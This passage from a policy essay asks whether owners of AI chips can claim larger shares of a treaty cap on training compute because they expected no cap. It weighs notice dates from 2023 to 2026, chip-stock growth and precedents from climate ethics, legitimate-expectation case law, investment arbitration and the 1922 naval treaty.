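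The strongest practical reply is that equal shares would give permits to countries that can't use them. In the worked example, at least 59 permits would go unused if their holders could neither sell them nor rent American machines. This reply does concern the cap, and it is strong if the treaty forbids both sales and rentals. Negotiators might forbid trade for fear that one buyer could collect enough permits for an unusually dangerous training run. They would then have a reason to give more permits to countries with chips, though they could still charge for those permits.

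The reply is much weaker if the treaty allows trade. In *Just Emissions*, Caney distinguishes the fair distribution of permits from the fair distribution of actual emissions, which can differ when people trade permits. If permits sold for $1 billion each, the United States could start with 4, buy another 71 from other countries for $71 billion, and do as much training as a matching share would allow.

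Trade in permits would not fully remove the effects of export controls, however. A country with permits but no chips could train its own models only if someone sold it chips or rented it machines. If the US government blocked both, the country's equal share would be worth only what its permits sold for, and the largest buyers would probably be American companies.

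## Did chip owners have reason to expect a cap?

An owner who accepts that buying early earns no right to a larger share can still complain about being caught off guard. The strength of that complaint depends on what the owner could have known. Suppose a town announces in March that it may clear a row of riverside houses to build a levee. A family that bought one in February has a real grievance, but a family that buys in April knows about the plan and probably pays less because of it.

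The same goes for chips. A chip might be worth $40,000 to a company that may train with it and $25,000 to one that may only run existing models. A buyer who saw a 20 percent chance of a cap would pay up to $37,000. If a cap came and governments made up the whole $15,000 loss, a buyer who had paid that price would have $40,000 of value for $37,000. When chips are scarce, buyers may not get any discount, but a company that has heard a warning can still buy fewer chips or sign shorter electricity contracts. It has little reason to do either if it expects full protection.

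So the owners' defense depends heavily on the notice date.

### When ignorance stopped excusing emitters

Climate philosophers have long argued about a similar date, which they often put at 1990. They argue that before then, people could reasonably be unaware that the climate was changing, that greenhouse gases were the cause, or that the change would harm anyone's basic interests. The Prindle Institute's *Climate Change and the Defense of Ignorance* gives the usual reason for choosing 1990, which is that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment that year. Meyer and Sanklecha extend the excuse of ignorance to 1995 at the latest, when the second report was published.

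A single date may not suit everybody. The Prindle Institute mentions evidence that Humble Oil, now ExxonMobil, knew about the problem earlier, so a motorist in 1985 might have had an excuse that the company selling the gasoline did not. Wündisch (2017) argues in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990* that individuals, unlike governments, may still have an excuse long after 1990, even if they are highly educated and can look up almost any data. The biggest chip owners resemble Humble Oil more than the motorist, because they employ AI researchers and do business with the laboratories whose leaders have warned about the danger.

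The climate date mostly helps decide who should pay for past harm. A chip owner's claim is about the future, and it depends on the owner having been unaware that governments might limit training, which is different from being unaware that training might be dangerous.

Years can pass between learning that an activity is harmful and learning that the government will limit it. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from new limits or seriously harmed the American economy. A utility that built a coal plant in 1998 could easily have known that coal warms the planet, but it also had good reason to expect that the federal government wouldn't limit its emissions soon. Even if that prediction was reasonable, the utility was betting that politicians would keep tolerating a known harm, and it is hard to see why other people should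 cover the loss when such a bet fails.

### Warnings and assurances since 2023

Chip owners have been in much the same position as that utility, with warnings and encouragement arriving together.

| Date | Warnings | Assurances |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if laboratories refuse. | |
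| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. | |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. | |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. | |
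| January 2025 | | Biden opens federal land to AI data centers. President Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order and hosts the launch of Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers. |
| May 2025 | | The Commerce Department says it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| July 2025 | | Trump signs an order to speed up permits for data centers. |
| Late 2025 | MIRI's researchers publish their draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. | |
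| July 2026 | The AI Futures Project publishes Plan A. Anthropic and OpenAI endorse a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. | |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The United States and China agree to hold a dialogue on AI. | Trump says he is reluctant to add guardrails. |
| November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two countries expect to exchange methods for testing models. | Bessent says they will go on competing. |

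The May 2023 statement warned of a danger without saying what governments should do about it. A government that believed the warning might have required safety tests or developer licenses. A company that read the statement had reason to expect some kind of regulation, but not necessarily a division of the world's compute.

The reporting rules came closer to a cap because they made training compute something that officials measure. But a company could still train as much as it liked if it told the authorities. Chip owners might well have suspected that a cap was coming, as a fishing captain might suspect a quota when she has to log her catch.

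The Future of Life Institute, MIRI's researchers and the AI Futures Project asked for limits on training. Their proposals made a cap easy to imagine, but an investor also had to judge how likely it was. Semafor's columnist wrote that Plan A read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. An investor could reasonably have thought the same in July 2026.

The two 2026 appeals about pace deserve more weight because of who made or endorsed them. In his essay, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. None of this is a formula for dividing compute, but a large chip owner can't easily dismiss a cap as a fringe idea once the head of a leading developer has asked for coordination on pace.

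An official proposal for a cap would be much stronger evidence, but no major government appears to have made one as of November 2026. The closest thing is a U.S.-China agreement reported that September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). According to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments agreed to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

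The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered a November 10 speech in which Bessent described the agenda. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, and he confirmed the plan for direct alerts about serious incidents. He didn't mention limiting compute. Governments that test models together might one day agree to limit them, but this agenda gave chip owners little reason to expect a cap.

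### How much the assurances were worth

Government support for data centers showed companies that officials wanted them to build. In September 2026, Trump addressed restrictions directly. The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. An owner who heard this could reasonably predict that the United States would not join a cap in the next few months.

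But Trump did not promise anyone a training allowance, and AI policy had already changed quickly. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, and the Diffusion Rule lasted four. Companies that welcomed those reversals also saw how easily a new president can undo a predecessor's decisions. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If AI chips last about five years, one bought in September 2026 would still be working in 2031, so his assurances could cover less than half of its life.

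The record therefore supports several dates for when owners had notice of a possible cap. They could have known about the alleged danger, and about calls for a pause, from the spring of 2023. By the end of 2025 they could have read a detailed treaty. From the summer of 2026 they knew that leading developers wanted to control the pace. A strict critic would choose 2023, while an owner could reply that notice begins only when a government proposes a cap. The summer of 2026 seems the most defensible date for large owners, because a cap by then had support inside the industry it would restrict. The choice depends on how likely a cap must be before a careful investor should plan for it, and reasonable people could choose an earlier date.

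### Most of the chips are new

The choice of date matters so much because the world's stock of chips grows so fast. Suppose the stock, measured in H100-equivalents, grows by a factor of *g* each year. Then the stock *t* years ago was *g^(−t)* of today's. Owners therefore acquired at least *1 − g^(−t)* of today's stock in the last *t* years, and more if some of the older chips have broken.

At *g* = 2.5, at least 60 percent of the stock is less than one year old, 84 percent less than two and 94 percent less than three. The 2.5 comes from Pilz and colleagues, who measured the annual growth in performance of leading AI supercomputers. The formula needs the growth rate for all chips, which could easily be higher or lower than the rate for the largest systems.

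Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates this from chip sales. In January 2026 it put growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By late October, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. The earlier estimate is higher partly because it includes 2023, when the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both estimates are for sales, and the stock grows at the same rate only if sales growth stays steady. In November Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. So 2.5 is close to the current figure for the whole stock, even though Pilz and colleagues were measuring something else.

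| Growth per year | Acquired in the last year | In the last two years | In the last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 91% | 97% |

We can check the formula against actual purchases. Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates from January 2026 add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold between the start of 2022 and September 2025. Buyers acquired about 70 percent of this computing power in the last year of that period and 94 percent in the last two. Only about 2 percent was sold before April 2023, when the pause letter had just come out. Another 39 percent was sold between then and the end of 2024, and 58 percent in the first nine months of 2025, almost all of it after Trump revoked Biden's order.

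These shares are slightly too high because the data leave out chips sold before 2022 and some manufacturers' sales before 2024. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that most of the confidence intervals span a factor of about two and that chips may take time to come online after delivery. But old chips would be a substantial part of the total only if the error were very large.

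The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2022 that 58 percent of the carbon dioxide people had emitted since 1850 was emitted before 1990. Emitters could therefore plead ignorance for more than half of past emissions, whereas chip owners could do so for hardly any of their chips if notice of a possible cap came in 2023.

An owner might object that a claim based on investment should count dollars instead of performance. Counting dollars helps the owner's case slightly, because older chips cost more for the same computing power. The cost estimates in the same data add up to about $285 billion for all the chips sold through September 2025. Buyers spent about 5 percent of that before April 2023 and about 60 percent in the final year, which accounts for 70 percent of the total when counting performance.

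### What the notice date does to the claim

Suppose a treaty counts chips on December 31, 2026, and caps training at half of what they could do. As in the earlier example, there are 100 permits for 200 units of capacity. The next table shows how many permits owners could use on chips they bought before they had notice, assuming that the stock has grown 2.5-fold a year throughout and that all the older chips still work.

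| Notice date | Chips bought after notice | Permits the earlier chips could use |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, the pause letter | 97% | 6 |
| October 2023, the reporting rule | 95% | 11 |
| End of 2025, after MIRI's draft treaty | 60% | 80 |
| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | 35% | 100 |
| September 2026, Amodei's essay | 24% | 100 |

With notice in March 2023, disappointed expectations could justify at most 6 of the 100 permits, and states would need another rule for the other 94. With notice in July 2026, the chips owned before then could use up the whole cap. Because the stock doubles in about nine months at this rate, expectations could justify every permit only if notice came about nine months or less before the baseline date. If negotiations took several years after notice, expectations would justify almost none of the permits by the time anyone counted the chips.

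An American negotiator could reply that a matching share depends on the proportion of chips held. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. If the American proportion was about the same before owners had notice of a cap, counting only older chips would still give the United States most of the permits.

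The arithmetic may be correct, but the owners expected to use their own machines, not to hold a share of world training. If only 3 percent of today's chips date from before notice, that expectation supports a claim to keep using those chips, but not a claim to 72 or 75 percent of all the training the world permits.

### Ordered before the warning, delivered after it

Counting chips by delivery date can be unfair to companies that committed to a data center much earlier. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an American data center takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips. A company whose chips arrived in December 2026 may have approved the building in late 2024, when there was much less support for a cap.

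A fairer test would compare the notice date with the last day the company could back out cheaply. If that day comes *L* years before delivery, the share of chips that owners committed to after notice is about *1 − g^(−(t − L))*. If notice came two years before the baseline date and owners committed one year before delivery, the share falls from 84 to 60 percent. If notice came in July 2026 and owners committed six months before delivery, they had by then already committed to nearly all the chips they held at the end of the year.

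The right length for *L* is unclear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips are the most expensive part of a data center and typically arrive at the end of construction. A company that approved a building in 2024 may have been able to reconsider buying the chips in 2026, unless it had signed a long-term contract for them.

Waiting would also have been expensive. In one model, presented as tentative, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million of its roughly $10 billion total value. If a cap would destroy half of that value, waiting a year to see whether one arrived would pay off only when the chance of a cap during that year was above about 11 percent. A company could therefore have taken all the warnings since 2023 seriously and still sensibly decided to build.

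But this is also why the company shouldn't expect others to bear the loss. By going ahead, it accepted the risk of a cap in return for the chance to earn the $543 million that a cautious rival would give up. It would be odd to let it keep the gain and pass the risk on to late entrants.

The warnings do not appear to have slowed spending. Tom's Hardware (2026), using numbers compiled by the *Financial Times*, put capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. The $670 billion mentioned earlier is a separate estimate for America's biggest technology companies. Worldwide, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026.

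If the four companies spread their planned 2026 spending evenly over the year, about $360 billion of it fell in the second half, when *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. Much of that probably followed earlier commitments, and some went into buildings or had nothing to do with AI. Those factors make the longer trend harder to explain. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, in the same month as the pause letter.

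Chip owners were also taking on more financial risk. In June 2026 a post listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They may have thought a cap very unlikely, but they chose to invest more during more than three years of public warnings, when they could have limited their potential losses instead.

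### Asking for a slowdown while buying chips

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* while their computing power was growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, about 94 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025 was less than two years old. OpenAI then committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

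A company can believe that everyone should slow down and also that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, so the obvious charge of hypocrisy isn't very convincing. Similarly, a driver can campaign for a lower speed limit while keeping up with the traffic.

A company that publicly supports pacing AI development can't plausibly claim a few months later that it never imagined a limit. If it asked for a limit, it also can't object to having one, though it may still dispute its share. How much it has conceded depends on what it supported, and a company that asked only for outside evaluators has not agreed to a cap on compute.

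However, giving outspoken companies an earlier notice date than quiet ones would be a mistake. Suppose two companies each ordered 10,000 chips in August 2026, and only one had endorsed the letter, though both could read it. If only the endorser lost its claim, companies would learn never to admit publicly that AI might need limits. Judging both by what was publicly known avoids this and leaves the endorser at very little disadvantage to a silent competitor.

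The companies that asked for a slowdown often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center that belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A firm-level matching share would go mainly to these owners. They can't say that the warnings came only from outsiders, because by July 2026 some of their largest customers were publicly asking for a slower pace.

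## Whose expectations count: individuals, firms or states

Meyer and Sanklecha wrote their defense of expectations for people whose way of life depended on emitting greenhouse gases. The companies that own most of the world's AI chips have certainly made plans for them, but a company has no life of its own to plan. Its owners decide its goals, as Lazou notes in *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves*, and a state's goals come from its citizens. Anyone who defends a company's expectation therefore has to say which people suffer when that expectation is not met.

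Companies can also spread risk in ways that people can't, since a shareholder can own a little of 500 companies. If someone has built her life around a long drive to work, a fuel tax may upset all of it.

### Regulatory risk as part of the price

Investors who know that laws change ask for a higher return, just as a buyer who foresees a cap pays less for a chip. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, and investors see a 3 percent chance each year of a cap that would destroy half its value. They expect to lose an average of $150 million a year, so they will build only if they expect to earn at least $150 million a year more than they would from a similar investment without this risk.

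If a government compensated investors for the loss, they would keep that extra income while taxpayers bore the risk. If the compensation came as permits, late entrants would bear the risk instead.

This argument assumes that investors saw the risk. They can't have demanded a higher return for the risk of a cap before anyone was discussing one, although they probably demanded something for unforeseen laws in general. They may also have misjudged the odds, but investors often misjudge demand for a product too, and governments don't usually compensate them for that.

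The companies' own reports help show what they expected. American companies must tell their shareholders about significant risks every year, and large technology companies list new regulation of AI among them. These passages are partly boilerplate and rarely mention anything as specific as a training cap, but they make it hard for a company to claim that it expected the law to stay the same.

### The people behind the company

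People other than shareholders also rely on a data center. Lazou lists others who lose when an industry shrinks, including workers, suppliers, customers, and towns that collect less tax and pay more in benefits. Lenders and pension savers belong on the list too.

Lenders have the weakest complaint of these, because they charged interest for the risk and shareholders absorb losses first. If a company borrowed $6 billion to build a $10 billion data center and a cap halved its value, the shareholders would lose their whole $4 billion and the lenders would lose $1 billion.

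Suppose a pension saver has $100,000 in a fund that tracks the stock market, with a quarter of it in companies that own many chips. She may never have chosen to invest in them. If a cap cut the value of those companies by 20 percent, she would lose $5,000, or 5 percent of her investment. Stock markets sometimes fall that much in a bad month, and she may be one of the people the cap protects.

Technicians at a remote site have more to lose, because their wages rarely compensate them for the risk of an international treaty. The town may have paid for a substation in expectation of tax revenue it hasn't yet received. A hospital that redesigned its record-keeping around yearly upgrades could keep its current AI model, but the upgrades might stop.

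Treaty negotiators should take these losses seriously, but a matching share is a poor way to do so. If a company received 15 permits worth $1 billion each, its shareholders would gain $15 billion, with no duty to pass any of it on to the technicians or the town. Permits would also be allocated by number of chips, although a site with 100,000 chips may employ hardly more people than one with 50,000. Late entrants also have workers and lenders.

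### What a misled company can claim

Lazou examines the same problem for owners of coal, oil and gas. Burning all proven reserves would release about 2,700 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, but emissions from 2020 onward had to stay within 1,150 gigatonnes for a two-thirds chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Most of the reserves therefore have to stay underground. When Norway's parliament withdrew its support for drilling off the Lofoten islands, the head of the industry's association complained that companies need predictability and weren't getting it.

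Lazou starts from the duty not to harm others wrongfully. Suppose you assure a friend that it won't rain, because you don't want to postpone a trip, and a downpour ruins his clothes. You are responsible for the clothes because you controlled what you told him, even though you didn't control the weather. Governments can harm companies in the same way by leading them to believe the law won't change.

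A government is responsible only if it could have foreseen that the company would form this belief, which requires the belief to be reasonable. Lazou judges reasonableness by the evidence the company *should* have had. A multinational can afford to investigate, so it has less excuse than a small firm.

On this test, Lazou thinks oil companies have a case, because governments learned about climate change, did little about it, and kept granting exploration licenses and paying subsidies. He accepts that the longer governments wait, the more legitimate the companies' expectation becomes. That again seems to reward companies that lobbied for the delay. But he also holds people responsible for false beliefs they could have avoided, and one could extend this to a company whose lobbying helped create the situation it relied on.

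Lazou doesn't require the expectation to be just. He imagines that Donald Trump convinces a developing country that the United States won't cut emissions, so the country spends heavily to prepare for a hotter climate. If a later president cuts emissions and the world avoids dangerous warming, Lazou thinks the United States should compensate the country for the wasted money.

Nobody may commit an injustice just to make someone else's false belief come true. An oil company can therefore claim what it spent in reliance on the government's signals, such as the cost of drilling platforms, but not the profits it hoped to make. Similarly, a government that misled a chip owner might owe it some compensation for wasted investment, but not permits to train if that meant taking them from people with a better claim.

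Green worried that governments would need costly and intrusive investigations to find out what everyone expected. Lazou replies that governments can leave claimants to prove their own case. This would work especially well for chip owners, because there are few large ones and they keep board minutes and investment plans.

### When the government has promised something

Someone who was promised something can insist on getting it, while someone who was merely misled can ask only for the money he wasted as a result.

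Governments have made surprisingly few promises of this kind to oil companies, because a law that permits drilling, like one that permits training, doesn't include a promise that it will stay in force. Licenses do include promises about the future, but they often last only about five years, and the investments take much longer to pay off. A government's habit of not changing laws suddenly doesn't necessarily imply a promise either, since a government can follow that habit without intending to give up its freedom to change the law.

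Even an explicit promise creates no right to something that wasn't the promiser's to give. If a robber promises an accomplice half the loot, the accomplice gains no right to the money. He might at most ask the robber to pay the cancellation fee for a holiday he booked because of the promise. A state that licenses more oil extraction than its fair share of the carbon budget allows is in a similar position to the robber.

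Promises still matter for choices that justice leaves open. Suppose the United States is entitled to 20 training permits and may distribute them at home as it likes. If it promises 3 of them to one company, that company gains a right that its rivals don't have. The promise affects who gets permits within the American share, but not whether that share is 20 or 75.

### Can a state hold expectations against other states?

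An American negotiator might say that the United States itself expected to keep its lead. Lazou rejects the parallel claim about fossil fuels, because no strong global regulator exists that could have misled states about the rules. This seems slightly hasty, since on Lazou's own account anyone can create a false expectation, including another state. If China had told the United States that it would accept quotas based on chip holdings, and American purchases had depended on that, the United States would have a grievance against China, but not against a country like Kenya that had given no such assurance.

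International law offers little support for a state's claim based on legitimate expectations. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, and the two governments discussed Bolivian access to the sea on and off from the 1920s until 2011. Bolivia then asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to declare that Chile had to negotiate, partly because Chile's conduct had created a legitimate expectation. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018), the judges noted that arbitrators use this idea when foreign investors sue states under treaties that guarantee fair treatment, but did not think this made it a principle of general international law. Daudet, the judge Bolivia had appointed, agreed on this point in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Daudet*.

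Bolivia also invoked estoppel, a rule that can stop a state from going back on what it told another. The other state must have relied on the statement, either to its own detriment or to the first state's advantage. The ICJ found that Chile had repeatedly said it was willing to negotiate, but had not said it was obliged to, and that Bolivia hadn't shown it had relied on Chile's statements to its detriment. The court also found that Chile hadn't accepted a duty by staying silent, since Bolivia couldn't point to a statement that called for a reply.

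Kenya has been silent about American chip purchases too. But no American government announced that each chip would carry a right to train under a future cap, so Kenya had nothing to dispute.

### Claiming a share on the strength of private chips

States own about 90 percent of the remaining proven fossil fuel resources, according to a study that Lazou cites, so their claims about those resources would concern their own property. American chips mostly belong to companies. A government may speak for its companies, as it does in trade disputes, but it can't claim more on their behalf than they could claim themselves. If the companies' complaint is that the US government misled them, that doesn't give the US government a claim against another country, such as Kenya.

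How the government distributes the permits also matters. If it obtained 75 permits by appealing to the owners' expectations and then auctioned them at home, it could hardly claim that the permits protected the owners, who would have to buy them.

A company's shareholders don't all live in its home country. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, including stakes in the big American cloud companies. If savers' expectations justify granting permits, some of the permits should go to Norway.

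A government could instead claim a share on behalf of its whole population, whose jobs and public services may depend on training. This claim would be much closer to the one Meyer and Sanklecha had in mind. Its size would depend on how heavily people rely on training, which might have little to do with the number of chips in the country.

### A home for life

Courts use the term "legitimate expectation" more narrowly than philosophers do. The best-known English case concerns Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled in a road accident in 1971. According to *Legitimate Expectation* (2001), a note on the case, she agreed in 1993 to leave her hospital for a purpose-built care facility because the health authority promised her a "home for life". Five years later the authority decided to close the facility for financial reasons. The law report in The Independent adds that seven other patients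 had moved with her and the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the closure was unlawful.

The court's approach depended on what an authority had said and to whom. If someone merely expects a general policy to continue, the authority must consider that expectation before changing the policy, but judges intervene only if the decision is irrational. If the authority has promised to consult people, judges will normally make it do so. Judges weigh the promise against the public interest mainly when an authority has made a contract-like promise of a particular benefit to a few people. In Coughlan, the authority had repeated an unconditional promise to a small group, and keeping it would have cost only money.

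When an English court finds for the claimant, it usually either declares what the law requires or quashes the decision, so that the authority has to reconsider. It rarely awards damages for a disappointed expectation. In Coughlan, the court upheld the order quashing the closure decision, but the authority could still make a new decision on better grounds.

Judges have since disagreed about how far her case extends. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Finucane* (2019) quotes Lord Carnwath's view that it covers clear, unqualified promises to an identifiable person or group. The commentary rejects the suggestion that claimants must also have relied on the promise to their detriment. Goudie's *Legitimate Expectation* (2019) reports the Supreme Court's position that judges decide whether breaking a clear promise is fair, and consider reliance among other factors.

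That position comes from a case about Pat Finucane, a Belfast solicitor whom loyalist paramilitaries murdered in collusion with British security forces. Ministers had promised a public inquiry. The UK Supreme Court's summary calls the promise unequivocal, but treats it as a policy statement about procedure, not as a benefit for a limited group. Irish Legal News' *No investigation into Pat Finucane’s death so far has been Article 2* explains that a government may go back on such a promise for "macro-political" reasons. A treaty to limit dangerous AI training would almost certainly count as such a reason.

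Claimants still sometimes win. In September 2025 the Upper Tribunal allowed a claim against the Home Secretary, according to One Pump Court's *R (HI) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. But the tribunal confirmed that claimants must prove that the government made a clear statement and exactly what that statement covered.

In May 2026 the High Court dismissed a far more sympathetic claim than a chip owner is likely to bring. The claimant said that the Taliban had murdered his son, who had served in an Afghan unit that worked with British special forces. On June 3, 2025, British officials wrote that he could apply to a relocation scheme himself, but they closed it without notice less than four weeks later. He argued that he could legitimately expect them either to consider his application or to warn him in time. In *EBA v Secretary of State for Defence*, Lord Justice Males (2026)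 held that the government had acted lawfully, and stressed that the court was not judging the morality of its decision.

Most large chip owners would go to American courts, which have no close equivalent of Coughlan's claim. They could argue there that a cap took their property without compensation. In the Penn Central case of 1978, the US Supreme Court considered, among other things, how far a rule had upset an owner's "investment-backed expectations". It let New York stop the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top, partly because they could go on using the station as before. The position of a chip owner who is still allowed to run existing models under a cap seems similar.

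A contract would help a chip owner more. In the Winstar case of 1996, the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress abolished accounting rules that regulators had promised them. The banks could sue for money but couldn't get the old rules back.

### Foreign investors and fair treatment

Foreign investors can sue a government before arbitrators if a treaty between their home country and that government allows it. Many of these treaties promise "fair and equitable treatment". An American company can't use them against the United States, but it might use one against a country where it has built a data center.

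A Spanish company, Tecmed, won a case of this kind in 2003 and was awarded about $5.5 million, after Mexico refused to renew the permit for its hazardous waste landfill. The arbitrators held that a state should behave consistently and transparently and respect the basic expectations on which an investor relied. Read broadly, that standard would protect many investors who had received no specific promise.

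The arbitrators in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* took a narrower view in 2016. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80 percent of each cigarette pack and had limited each brand to one version. The arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim, finding that general laws don't normally create an expectation that they will stay the same, and that makers of harmful products should expect stricter rules. If training is dangerous enough to justify a cap, owners of the chips used for it are in a similar position.

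Foreign investors in Spanish solar power got different results when they challenged different subsidy cuts. In 2007 the government guaranteed high prices for solar power, and foreign funds invested heavily. It began cutting the payments in 2010 and later replaced the scheme. The investors in the Charanne case, which concerned only the early cuts, lost in 2016 because the original decree was a general rule and not a specific commitment to them. A year later, the arbitrators in the Eiser case awarded investors €128 million because the new scheme had destroyed nearly all the value of their investment. A committee annulled that award in 2020, though only because one arbitrator had not disclosed links to an expert witness.

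Two further Spanish cases are relevant to chip owners. The investors in the Masdar case won in 2018, partly because officials had confirmed the terms in writing for their particular plants. The investors in the Isolux case lost in 2016, partly because they invested when Spain was already changing the rules.

The law firm Aceris Law says states may change their laws, but a "drastic or discriminatory change" can violate an investor's expectations. A cap that suddenly halved all training might be drastic, but it would treat domestic and foreign owners alike, and the danger to the public would give the state a strong defense.

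Two decisions in 2025 showed that even a winning investor may not get paid, for reasons unrelated to what investors may legitimately expect. In March the European Commission decided that Spain couldn't pay a €101 million award to the investor Antin because the payment would be illegal state aid. The oil company Rockhopper had won a €190 million award against Italy over a ban on drilling near the coast, but in June a committee annulled it because one arbitrator had failed to disclose certain facts.

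### A data center with permits and a subsidy

The company with 10,000 chips had a tax break, a grid connection and praise from ministers. Suppose it also has a building permit and a contract that fixes the tax break for ten years, but nobody has told it that training will remain unlimited. The table shows roughly what the company could enforce, with a written training agreement added for comparison. The details would vary by country.

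| What the company received | What it may be able to enforce | What it could not claim |
|---|---|---|
| A building permit and grid connection | A fair procedure before officials withdraw them | Permission to use the chips in any way it likes |
| A contract for a ten-year tax break | The tax break, or money in its place | A training allowance |
| A minister's speech in praise of AI | Probably nothing | A training allowance |
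| A law that allowed training when it built | Consultation, if officials had promised it | Permission to train after the law changes |
| A written agreement that it may train with 10,000 chips for ten years | Money, or possibly permits from the national share | A larger national share |

The government could honor everything in the first four rows and still enforce the cap. The company would keep its building, electricity and tax break, and use them to run existing models. If the tax break required the company to train a new model every year, the government couldn't fairly demand the money back after prohibiting the training.

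Only the agreement in the last row concerns training itself. Suppose the government has 20 permits under the treaty, and the company wins a court case that entitles it to 5 of them. The government then has 15 left for everyone else in the country, unless the company agrees to take money instead. It can't demand 5 more from other states, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't let a state use its own domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

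If every government had promised its companies full use of their chips, and the cap allowed half of that, governments would have promised 200 permits for every 100 that exist. Each company might have a good case against its own government, but there wouldn't be enough permits to satisfy all the judgments.

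## What happened when past use set the quotas

Governments used grandfathering for battleships in 1922, claims on the deep seabed in 1982, Icelandic cod in 1984, ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987 and carbon dioxide in 2005.

### Battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in a naval race that strained all three budgets. At a conference in Washington that November, President Warren Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). They would also scrap many existing ones and limit the rest, taking existing strength into account. The proposed ratio was 10 for the United States, 10 for Britain and 6 for Japan.

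The delegates disagreed about what "existing strength" meant, and each government's way of counting gave roughly the ratio its admirals wanted. Hughes counted the work already done on unfinished ships, which favored the United States because it had spent over $330 million on its 15. The historian Tadashi Nakatani reports in *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) that Japan's delegates started from a count of 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan. Japanese naval planners thought they needed at least 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners largely agreed, so they wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent.

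The dispute centered on a single battleship, the Mutsu. Hughes had put it on the scrap list as launched but unfinished, while Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in commission, according to Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*. Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up an older ship instead. In return, according to the official statement in Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, the United States would complete two ships that were about 90 percent finished and Britain could build two new ones, though both had to scrap older ships. The dispute over whether the Mutsu was finished therefore led to four additional modern battleships.

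The final treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of replacement capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Salmond, who represented New Zealand, counted 30 American, 20 British and 18 Japanese ships to be destroyed or disarmed (*Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, 1922). France and Italy scrapped nothing. Supporters of a larger French quota wanted 300,000 tons. They argued that France would have had 500,000 tons if it had not stopped building when the war broke out, and that a proportional cut should start from that figure. China could make a similar argument about the chips that export controls kept it from buying, but the French example suggests that negotiators may not accept it.

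Negotiators also applied the ratio to aircraft carriers, which the United States and Japan had barely begun to build. Japan's carrier limit was 81,000 tons, again exactly 60 percent of the United States' 135,000. If negotiators agreed on compute shares based on today's chips, they might reuse those shares for whatever hardware replaces them.

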